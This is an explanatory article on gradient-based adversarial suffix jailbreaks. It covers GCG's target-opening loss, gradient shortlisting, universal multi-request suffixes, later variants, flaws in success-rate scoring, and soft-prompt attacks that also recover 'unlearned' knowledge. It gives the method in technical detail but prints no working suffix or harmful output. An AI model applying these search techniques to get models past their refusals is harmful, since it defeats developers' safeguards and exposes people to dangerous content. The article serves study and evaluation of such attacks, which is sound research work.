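# Gradient-based adversarial suffixes: how they jailbreak language models, and whether their unnatural text makes them an unrealistic threat

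## What is an adversarial suffix, and what would make it a realistic threat?

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually unreadable, that someone adds to the end of a forbidden request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. A computer search finds the string by trying changes to it and keeping the ones that make the wanted answer more likely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers still use as a standard test. For example, *TERM* (2026) tests a new defence against seven families of attack, including GCG.

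Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and the chatbot refuses. The user sends the same request again, followed by an adversarial suffix, which is a short jumble of word fragments and punctuation. This time the chatbot begins by agreeing to help, then gives the instructions. Zou and colleagues leave the request itself unchanged, with no disguise, cover story or translation, because they want a universal suffix, meaning one string that works on many different requests and that anyone could paste after their own.

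Researchers disagree about how much danger adversarial suffixes pose outside the laboratory, and much of the disagreement concerns how odd the strings look.

### What the model reads

Software splits text into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers. Those numbers could in principle take any value, but each token has one fixed embedding, so someone typing text can only give the model embeddings that belong to tokens in the vocabulary.

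A chatbot's user controls only part of the input. The application puts every message in a chat template, which usually starts with a system prompt where the developer describes the model's job, then has marker tokens showing where the user's message begins and ends, then a marker that opens the reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the attacker can write anything inside the message but cannot change the markers. The application therefore sets the last tokens before the reply, and an attacker's string has to influence the reply despite the tokens in between.

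Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. They are first trained on huge amounts of internet text, and at that stage they continue whatever text they receive, including offensive material. Developers then tune them on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human ratings of their answers, until they help with most requests and refuse some. Zou and colleagues describe this tuning as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce the harmful content, so a suffix only has to get past the refusal.

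The search for a suffix relies on gradients. The attacker starts with a number that measures how far the model is from giving the wanted answer. The gradient shows how much, and in which direction, that number would change if each value used to calculate it were nudged slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the input. This is easy to use with a picture, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for another vocabulary entry. On text, the gradient therefore only suggests which swaps are worth trying.

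Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. In practice, access can fall between the two. *TASO* (2025), whose assumptions are typical of attack papers, gives its attacker white-box access to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek and black-box access to OpenAI's models. But even the black-box attacker sees some token probabilities, because OpenAI's interface returned them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens.

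### Jailbreaks, injections and success rates

The bomb example is a jailbreak because the user gets the model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim. Somebody else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds some confusion by calling the hidden-instruction attack "indirect" prompt injection and some attacks by the user "direct" prompt injection.

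Who might see the unreadable text depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues note that a malicious user doesn't need stealth, because nobody else is party to the conversation. Someone who plants text in another person's email may face tighter limits, because that person might see it.

Papers report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which the attack gets a harmful answer according to some judge. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another model, and it can be wrong. Carlini and colleagues only checked whether replies contained a chosen toxic word, so they counted as a success a reply in which the model swore, said it was kidding and politely offered help.

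*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates when the comparison isn't valid. The rate depends on the judge, the set of requests, what the attacker may do and how many tries count as one attempt, so percentages from different papers are weak evidence of which attack is stronger. The number of tries alone can change the rate greatly. If an attack works on one try in ten, fifty independent tries will produce at least one success 99.5% of the time, and a paper could report either 10% or 99.5% as the success rate.

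### From trigger strings to suffixes

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any text. They started with a filler word repeated to the desired length, used the gradient to shortlist replacements for each position, and kept swapping tokens until the target output became likely across batches of examples.

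Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1% on the pairs where it does follow. Six tokens placed before a user's text made GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples.

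That last trigger worked about as often on a GPT-2 model three times the size of the one used in the search. Wallace and colleagues recognized the security risk that one skilled person could find a trigger and anyone could then use it without access to the target model's internals. They also saw that the GPT-2 triggers were weak because they were nonsense, and suggested that later work look for grammatical ones, partly because those would be harder to notice.

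GPT-2, however, had not been trained to refuse requests, as the chat models of 2023 had. In June of that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that existing text attacks mostly failed against such chat models. They tested two leading search methods, ARCA and GBDA, letting each change 30 tokens of the user's message to elicit only one to three tokens of toxic text in the reply. With the adversarial tokens after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on a LLaMA model without safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

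Safety training cannot explain all of ARCA's failures in this experiment, even though it appeared to have worked. When the adversarial tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded 2% of the time on the LLaMA model, which had no safety training, compared with 6% on Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether attacks were failing because the models were strong or because the attacks were weak. They used brute force on GPT-2 to build puzzles with a known solution, an input that makes the model produce some output it would otherwise give about once in a million times. A good enough search should solve every puzzle. ARCA solved 11.1%, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, and GBDA never solved more than 10%. Because these attacks miss solutions known to exist, their failure against a model doesn't show that the model is safe.

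Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images. These systems convert an image into embeddings and pass them to the language model, so an attacker can follow the gradient by adjusting pixels smoothly, without having to choose from a fixed set of tokens. Every attack succeeded on all four systems they tried. Since some embeddings could make the models misbehave, they conjectured that some text could too, and that a better search would find it.

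A month later, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture. Their team included two of the people behind it, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr. With GCG, they obtained harmful behaviour from Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests. That figure measures compliance with harmful requests, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 8%, which measures toxic words. But Zou and colleagues also ran GBDA on their own test, where it never produced the exact target text, while GCG did so 88 times in 100. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never had.

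### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

Security researchers judge an attack against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that work on fooling image classifiers had mostly failed to specify one. Many papers defended against changes too small for a person to notice, but real attackers seldom need their changes to go unnoticed. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match must get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to work and will put up with a cropped picture.

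To remedy this, they proposed specifying the attacker's goal and knowledge, the inputs the attacker may submit, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. They distinguished "non-suspicious" inputs, which must look real to a human, from "unconstrained" inputs, which can be anything. An unreadable suffix is therefore allowed only when inputs are unconstrained. The order of moves matters just as much. A defender who has already seen the attacker's strings can learn to recognise them, but an attacker who knows the defence can search for strings that get past it.

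People who call suffix attacks unrealistic may mean any of four things. Later sections test each one separately, because an answer to one may not answer the rest. For example, a string could get past every filter and still take more effort than a criminal is willing to make.

The most common objection is that the text stands out from ordinary traffic, so a filter or a moderator would catch it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) raises this objection to the 2019 triggers, describing them as ungrammatical strings that simple rules can detect. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often dismiss attacks with high perplexity (text that is very improbable under a language model) as impractical. Boreiko and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the search for a suffix can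 take the filter into account. Experiments can test whether they are right, but the attackers in those experiments must know about the filter.

A separate claim is that attackers do not send such text, whether or not it would work. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI products to find their weaknesses. They found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, and that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than suffixes do. They quote an earlier study's slogan that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". This is good evidence about what attackers do while the easy methods work, but weaker evidence about what they would do if those methods stopped working.

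Bullwinkel and colleagues add that gradient methods take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Vassilev and colleagues, however, treat openly released models as a feasible way around the lack of access. The attacker runs the search on a model that anyone can download, then tries the resulting string on the closed model. The strength of the access objection therefore depends on how often such strings transfer, and to which models.

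The remaining complaint is that honest users would never type a suffix, so a successful attack is weak evidence of how the model behaves with them. Carlini and colleagues partly answer this by separating two reasons for studying adversarial inputs. A real adversary may send them, and they can help researchers learn the worst a system can do. An engineer might study a self-driving car in the most hostile conditions imaginable for the second reason, without believing that anyone is trying to crash it. The string doesn't have to look natural for that purpose. But the complaint does hold against anyone who finds a suffix and concludes that the model is unsafe in general, because a model can fail on 99 of 100 requests with a suffix attached and still refuse nearly all of them without one.

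## How does a gradient search find a suffix?

GCG starts with a row of placeholder tokens after the request. At each step it makes a batch of copies with one token changed in each, measures how likely each copy makes the wanted reply, and continues from the best one. Zou and colleagues took the parts of the search from earlier work, and they credit the attack's success to how they combined them.

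### The target is the start of the reply

The search works by reducing a number called the loss. Zou and colleagues give two reasons not to base the loss on how likely the model is to produce one complete harmful answer written by the attacker. First, a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes may be unlikely even from a model that is willing to help. Second, a suffix tuned to one answer is no use for other requests, so it could never be universal.

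The search targets only the opening of the reply, a short phrase in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The model then writes the rest. This tends to work because a language model continues whatever text is already there, including its own. After an opening that introduces a set of instructions, the instructions are a much more likely continuation than a refusal. People who write jailbreaks by hand already knew this, and some told the model to begin by agreeing. Zou and colleagues found that this had only marginal success, so they searched for tokens that make the opening likely.

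The opening restates the request because a suffix can too easily make the model agree without doing the harmful task. In the image attacks of Carlini and colleagues, targeting the first token of the reply was often enough. But a text suffix could instruct the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the model would agree and tell one. Naming the harmful task in the target prevents this.

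The model gives a probability for each next token, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones in place. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. A loss of 2.0 means a probability of e^(−2.0), or about 13.5%. For an opening of ten tokens, that is an average probability of about 82% per token, so a model can be fairly likely to produce each token and still usually produce a different opening.

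### From the gradient to a shortlist

With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token. Testing them all would take 640,000 runs of the model per step. GCG instead roughly estimates the effect of each change using one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

To do this, the program represents each position in the suffix as a one-hot vector, which is a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. It then multiplies each token's embedding by its number and adds up the results. This gives the embedding of the current token, because all the other terms are zero.

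The same sum also works with fractions, such as 0.99 of the current token and 0.01 of another. Nobody could type that mixture, but the model can still compute a loss for it, and therefore a gradient. For each token in the vocabulary, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if a little of that token were added to the mixture.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out the estimate that follows from this. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. Then, for a swap from the current token to a new one:

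estimated new loss = current loss + g · (new embedding − current embedding)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new token.

In the 2023 experiments, GCG shortlisted the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each of the suffix's 20 positions, giving 5,120 possible swaps. It drew 512 of them at random, ran the model on each altered suffix and measured the exact loss. The suffix with the lowest loss became the starting point for the next step. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best swap it tested at each step without planning ahead, and a "coordinate" is one position in the suffix.

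Here is an invented example. The current suffix has a loss of 2.0, so the opening has a probability of 0.135. The search tests three swaps:

| Swap | Estimated loss | Measured loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.122 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.247 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.150 |

Swap A has the best estimate, but it makes the suffix slightly worse. A search that relied on the estimates alone would have chosen it. GCG instead chooses swap B, which nearly doubles the probability of the opening.

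Estimates go wrong like this because a Taylor approximation is most accurate close to the starting point, and a new token's embedding can be far from the current one's. The search must replace whole tokens, so it can't take a small step towards a new one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a gradient search for tokens that language models mishandle, makes this point and adds that GCG compensates by testing large batches of candidates.

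GCG also doesn't rely much on the exact order of the estimates. The gradient determines which tokens make the shortlist, but GCG draws from the shortlist at random, so the token ranked 256th at a position is as likely to be tested as the one ranked first.

An estimate of the gradient that takes less compute might therefore be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state, without a backward pass. In a one-step attack that changes embeddings directly, this raised the number of successful attacks per second by 532%, but only 6.8% of attempts worked on the model Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.6% using the true gradient. GCG would save much less time this way, because it makes only one backward pass for every 512 candidates it tests.

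The loss can also rise temporarily during a GCG search. In Zou and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the best candidate in each batch replaces the current suffix even if that candidate has a higher loss.

### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

The one-hot gradient comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changed single letters in news articles so that a classifier would assign them to the wrong topic. HotFlip chooses changes by their estimated effects, without measuring the actual effects of the alternatives. It uses a beam search to find several changes that work together, keeping multiple partly altered versions of an article at once. For more than 90% of articles, this made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence in its choice.

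Unlike jailbreakers, Ebrahimi and colleagues had to preserve the meaning of the text they altered. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so it doesn't count as an attack. When they swapped whole words under rules meant to preserve meaning, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

No text added to a harmful request should get a chatbot to comply, so an attacker is free to add junk. Most earlier researchers attacked classifiers, and breaking a classifier with junk text proves little. Zou and colleagues suspect that this difference is partly why nobody had built a working attack like theirs before.

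*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the exact tests. Its search, a variant of the one by Wallace and colleagues, takes one position, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, runs the model with each and keeps the best. The researchers wanted to find out what language models already knew, not to attack them. They searched for words that, when added to a film review, led a model to fill in a blank with a word of the right sentiment. The resulting prompts were mostly nonsense, but with one of them RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt that the researchers had written themselves.

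At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps across all positions. When Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same shortlist size and 512 tests per step, GCG did much better on the harder tasks, an effect they found surprisingly large for a seemingly minor change.

This is probably because some positions have no useful swap at a given moment, and AutoPrompt can spend a whole step on one of them. The settings may have added to the difference. A shortlist of 256 tokens at one position yields only 256 different suffixes, so half of AutoPrompt's tests were unnecessary, whereas GCG had 5,120 possible suffixes to test.

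### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far produces a suffix for one request. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues run it on 25 requests at once. All 25 share the same suffix, but each has its own target opening because the opening restates the request. The algorithm limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients together to make the shortlist. It chooses between candidates by adding up their losses across the requests, so it usually rejects a swap that helps with one request but hurts with several others.

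The algorithm begins with a single request and adds the next one only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using all 25 requests from the start. The universal search takes much more computation than a search on one request, because the program has to run every candidate on every request it has added. A full search of 256,000 candidates could take up to 6.4 million runs.

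The losses can also come from several models. If the models divide text into the same tokens, their gradients have one entry for each token in the same vocabulary, so the program can simply add them together. Zou and colleagues did this with two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run with two further models, hoping the suffix would also work on models they could not inspect. The results are in a later section.

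### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark called AdvBench to measure the attack. It contains 500 harmful strings, between 3 and 44 tokens long, which the model has to reproduce exactly. It also contains 500 harmful requests, for which the attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply.

They attacked two open chat models with seven billion parameters each, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every method could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. At 512 candidates a step, GCG made 256,000 tests to produce one suffix. The table gives the success rates in percent:

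| Task | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| Harmful request, with its own suffix | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| The 25 requests used to find a universal suffix | 100 | 96 | 88 | 36 |
| 100 unseen requests, with the same universal suffix | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

PEZ and GBDA, two methods that work through embeddings and belong to the next section, never produced an exact string on either model.

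AutoPrompt's universal suffix worked as well as GCG's on unseen requests to Vicuna, because Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that a better search didn't help. GCG did better on Llama 2 and on tests that required the model to produce an exact string rather than any compliant answer.

An attacker can also reuse a universal suffix on requests that weren't part of the search. On Llama 2, the success rate fell only from 88% on the 25 requests in the search to 84% on new ones. It would have fallen much further if the suffixes had only exploited peculiarities of those 25 requests.

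On Llama 2, a single suffix optimized for 25 requests succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 56% for suffixes optimized for one request each. This is surprising because one request would seem easier to satisfy than 25. It may be that a search on a single request can get stuck on a suffix that makes the opening more likely without weakening the refusal. Such a suffix would fail once the algorithm added more requests.

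Xu and colleagues obtained similar results when they ran the original method, GCG, on a selection of AdvBench requests. Their success rates were 98% on a slightly newer Vicuna and 54% on Llama 2, compared with the 99% and 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for suffixes made for one request each.

### What later work changed

Researchers have since modified nearly every part of the search, and AI agents have begun to write search algorithms too (discussed in a later section). Much of this work still targets Llama-2-7B-Chat. This makes the changes easier to follow, but it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

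The starting suffix can strongly affect whether the search succeeds. A 2025 variant called I-GCG first finds a suffix for an easy request, then starts from that suffix when it attacks harder ones. In tests by Xu and colleagues, I-GCG succeeded on every Llama 2 request when it started this way, but on 68% when it started from a fixed suffix, even though it could then run for up to 1,000 steps instead of 500. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) also reports that the starting text strongly affected success when GCG was used for a different task, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Prompts optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses.

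Xu and colleagues mainly changed the loss. GCG relies on the assumption that a model which begins by agreeing will go on to help, but the model sometimes opens as the attacker wanted and then refuses, or delivers something harmless under a harmful title, such as a safe program with a dangerous name. The new loss first rewards the opening while penalising refusals that might come after it. Once the opening appears, the loss penalises the continuation that the model has just produced, which pushes the search towards a different one.

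Xu and colleagues also changed how the search ranks candidate tokens. The usual estimate combines the direction in which a swap moves the embedding with how far it moves it, so a distant token can get a good estimate even if it lies mostly in the wrong direction. The approximation is also least reliable at long distances. They therefore keep only the tokens that lie closest to the right direction, then favour those with the largest estimated gain.

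With both changes and a fixed starting suffix, their attack succeeded on 92% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 68% for I-GCG. It needed 305 steps on average, compared with 604. Each step took 6 to 7 seconds instead of 5.7, but the search still took at least a third less time.

Most of the improvement came from the change to the loss. When Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately, the new ranking alone raised the success rate from 55% to 65%. The rate then rose to 100% when they added the penalty on refusals and dropped I-GCG's target wording, which requires the model to describe its own answer as harmful. They argue that this wording hinders the attack because safety training has taught the model to avoid harmful answers.

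The adversarial tokens don't have to come at the end. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests with the tokens placed either before the request (a prefix) or after it (a suffix). On Qwen2.5-7B, prefixes succeeded 60% of the time and suffixes 45%. On Mistral-7B, prefixes succeeded 71% of the time and suffixes 94%. Suffixes also did slightly better on the other three models, including Llama 2, where they succeeded 40% of the time and prefixes 35%.

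A developer who tests a model only with suffixes may therefore overestimate how well it resists the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string as a prefix and as a suffix, counting a success if either worked. This raised the success rate for prefixes on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, though some of the increase is expected because the attacker gets two attempts per request.

Another 2026 variant splits the steps among several searches. GCG follows a single suffix from beginning to end, but the suffix with the lowest loss at an early step may not lead to the best one later. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) run ten searches of 30 steps each, continue the four most promising for another 50 steps each, and choose the best of all the resulting suffixes. The total is 500 steps, the same as one long search.

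When choosing between suffixes, one version of the search gives extra weight to the half of the requests with the highest losses. The ordinary loss is an average over all requests, so it can keep falling because of requests that the suffix has already jailbroken, even if the loss on the difficult ones doesn't fall.

For a universal suffix on Llama 2, this raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% and cut the search time on a consumer graphics card from 471 minutes to 195, with the same number of steps. The success rate was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used their selection rule only to decide which searches to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to pick the final suffix, so breadth doesn't explain all of the improvement. Their prompts also told the model in plain language how to begin its reply, so the unreadable tokens did not produce these rates alone.

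Such methods are hard to rank because an attack can evidently do very well at one task and poorly at another. I-GCG beat GCG on Llama 2 by 100% to 54% in tests by Xu and colleagues, but lost to it by 29.8% to 43.7% in tests by Xiao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues made a separate suffix for each AdvBench request, while Xiao and colleagues made one suffix from 20 requests and tried it on 200 from HarmBench, a different benchmark.

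### When a reply counts as a success

A program can check whether a model has reproduced a harmful string by comparing the two texts. It is harder to decide whether a reply makes a reasonable attempt at a harmful request, and Zou and colleagues note that this may take human judgement. As a shortcut, many studies of GCG have used a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help, and counts every reply without one as a success.

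The shortcut makes mistakes both ways. Gibberish, a change of subject or a harmless program with a dangerous name all count as successes, while a harmful answer that includes an apology counts as a failure. It especially inflates GCG's success rate, because the search looks for suffixes that make the model open with agreement, and such a reply is less likely to contain a stock refusal, whether or not anything harmful comes next.

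Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured the effect. They attacked three open models with GCG, running each attack ten times from different random starts. They scored the replies with the phrase check and also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each reply was harmful. These are the success rates in percent, where "coding" refers to a second set of requests for harmful programs:

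| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, coding | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | – | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, coding | – | 12.3 |

On AdvBench, the success rate was about 30 percentage points higher by the phrase check than by GPT-4o. For every 100 successes the phrase check counted, GPT-4o counted about 67 on the Qwen model and 58 on the LLaMA model. The gap was smaller for coding requests, at 27 points on Qwen and 17 on LLaMA.

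No such comparison exists for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, because the phrase check was useless on it. The model's output includes its reasoning, which rarely contains the stock phrases. The evidence that the check overstates success therefore comes from two very small models.

Larger models may resist the attack better, as Tan and colleagues infer from the 4.0%, but their experiment is a weak test of this. The three models come from different developers, so they differ in much more than size. The searches were also short, with 100 candidates at each of 200 steps. The total of 20,000 tests is less than a tenth of the number in 2023, and a short search is most likely to fail on a model that is hard to attack.

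GPT-4o's judgments are also imperfect. Tan and colleagues gave it the reply but not the request, so it could not assess whether the reply answered the request. Xu and colleagues are more careful. They use the phrase check only to discard refusals, then have GPT-4 assess the remaining replies, and then have people confirm the result.

How success is scored can also change which method appears better. Tan and colleagues tested a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the variant raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, as measured by the phrase check. When GPT-4o judged success, the rate went from 39.9% to 37.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

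## What are soft prompts, and who could use them?

A soft prompt is a sequence of embeddings optimised directly, rather than by choosing tokens. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can skip the step that looks up each token's embedding, pass in any numbers, and adjust them a little at a time. GCG has to test its candidates because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as swapping a token, but small adjustments avoid this problem.

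Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a model to a task, such as classifying text, without changing its weights. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) used them to stop open models from refusing.

### Following the gradient directly

The attack leaves the request alone and places one, five or 20 extra embeddings after it. As in GCG, the loss measures how far the model is from opening its reply with agreement. Each step changes all the extra embeddings by this rule:

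new e_adv = e_adv − α · sign(∇L(F(e ‖ e_adv), y))

Here e is the request's embeddings, which stay fixed, and e_adv is the soft prompt. The symbol ‖ joins the two into one input. F is the model, y is the target opening, and L is the loss, which compares the model's predictions with y. The gradient ∇L has one entry for every number in the soft prompt. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if raising that number would raise the loss, or −1 if it would lower it. The step size α was 0.001.

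Suppose two of the numbers in the soft prompt are 0.030 and −0.012, and their gradient entries are 5.0 and −0.2. The rule lowers the first number to 0.029, because raising it would raise the loss, and raises the second to −0.011, because that would lower the loss. Both numbers change by 0.001, although the first gradient entry is 25 times the size of the second. Schwinn and colleagues tried four other rules, including ordinary gradient descent, and found this one the most stable.

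Each embedding in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 contains 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 20 embeddings has 81,920. One backward pass gives a direction for changing each number, and the attack changes them all at once, in steps small enough for the gradient to be a reasonable guide. GCG changes only one token per step. The embeddings in a soft prompt can also be any points in the embedding space, not just the 32,000 that correspond to tokens in the vocabulary. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far the soft prompt could move. When they optimized one for a single request, it took nine steps on average to get an affirmative response from the model.

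A newer attack, described in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), adjusts the embeddings of the request's own tokens instead of adding anything to the request, so the visible prompt doesn't change. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided changing those embeddings because they feared it would make the model's replies worse.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models of about seven billion parameters, using 520 harmful requests. They made individual soft prompts, one for each request, and universal ones shared by all requests. Each attack ran for 200 steps, and they checked the model's reply every ten steps.

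The table gives success rates in percent for the two chat models, with soft prompts of 20 embeddings. Under "Any step", a request counts as a success if any of the checked replies was successful. Under "One step", only one reply is considered. This is the first reply with the target opening for an individual soft prompt, and the reply at the last step for a universal one.

| Model and attack | Any step | One step |
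|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, individual | 100 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2, universal | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| Vicuna, individual | 97.9 | 93.3 |
| Vicuna, universal | 97.7 | 71.2 |

Counting a success at any step is reasonable for an attacker at home, who can keep trying at no risk, but it would overstate how well an attack works on a service that bans people after a few attempts.

On the other two models, Llama Guard and Mistral 7B, every attack succeeded at least 93% of the time by either count. These results show less about safety training, because Llama Guard is a tool for moderating conversations and this version of Mistral 7B had no safety training.

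The scoring was also loose. Schwinn and colleagues used the check for stock refusal phrases, whose faults the previous section described. On Mistral, 12 requests almost always failed, and 11 of them contain the word "illegal", so the check may have counted obedient answers containing that word as refusals. Their appendix also describes generating text after the request, the soft prompt and the target opening. If they supplied that opening themselves, it would explain part of the success. They also used a program that scores how toxic a text is. Its scores rose significantly on three models but not on Vicuna, though it often misses harm that isn't expressed in explicit language.

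They then compared the attack with fine-tuning, in which the attacker changes the model's weights. They optimised a universal soft prompt for Llama 2 on 130 requests and tested it on the other 390. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 examples from a set of harmful conversations published by Anthropic. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the test requests. The soft prompt matched that rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using less memory than fine-tuning.

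That is a difference of about 19 requests in 390, from one fine-tuning run on different data, so it doesn't establish that soft prompts are the stronger method. The result does show that they take little compute, and they need no examples of harmful answers. Running the search for longer didn't help, probably because it had begun to fit its 130 requests too closely. After 200 steps, the success rate on unseen requests was 89.7% for a soft prompt of one embedding and 66.9% for one of 20.

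The last experiments concerned unlearning, or training a model to forget something. Other researchers had tuned a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model got 34.5% right and the unlearned one 3.6%. With a universal soft prompt, the unlearned model produced the right answer to 30.9% of the questions at least once in 100 steps. The target openings expressed agreement to answer but did not contain the answers, so the weights must still have held much of the knowledge.

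Most of this recovery, however, came from asking repeatedly. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 random answers to each question, with no attack, they recovered 27.8%. The best soft prompt result also relied on reading out predictions from the model's intermediate layers. Using only the final layer, soft prompts recovered 25.5%. There is good evidence that the forgetting was incomplete, but weaker evidence that exposing it requires a soft prompt. On a second test, about invented facts, soft prompts roughly doubled the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0.26–0.28 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

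### Turning a soft prompt back into text

Typed text can only produce the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the vectors in a soft prompt usually match none of them. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites an earlier finding that soft prompts are out of distribution, or statistically unlike the vocabulary's embeddings.

An attacker also can't carry a soft prompt from one model to another. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) explains that models differ in how many numbers an embedding has and in what those numbers represent. For the same reason, an attacker can't optimize a soft prompt by adding up the gradients of several models, which is how Zou and colleagues found suffixes that worked on more than one.

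A soft prompt can be converted to text by replacing each embedding with that of the nearest token, which *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes as perhaps the most straightforward way to interpret a soft prompt. However, *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports that this makes an effective soft prompt much worse. The search lowered the loss at one exact point, and the nearest token's embedding may be far from it.

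Two methods try to reach real tokens during the search instead of at the end. The first, PEZ, by Wen and colleagues, keeps a soft prompt throughout the search. At each step, it makes a copy of the soft prompt with every embedding replaced by the nearest token's, calculates the gradient at that copy, and uses it to update the soft prompt. If the search kept only the tokens, a small change would often be lost because the nearest token would still be the same one. Keeping the soft prompt lets small changes add up until a different token is nearest.

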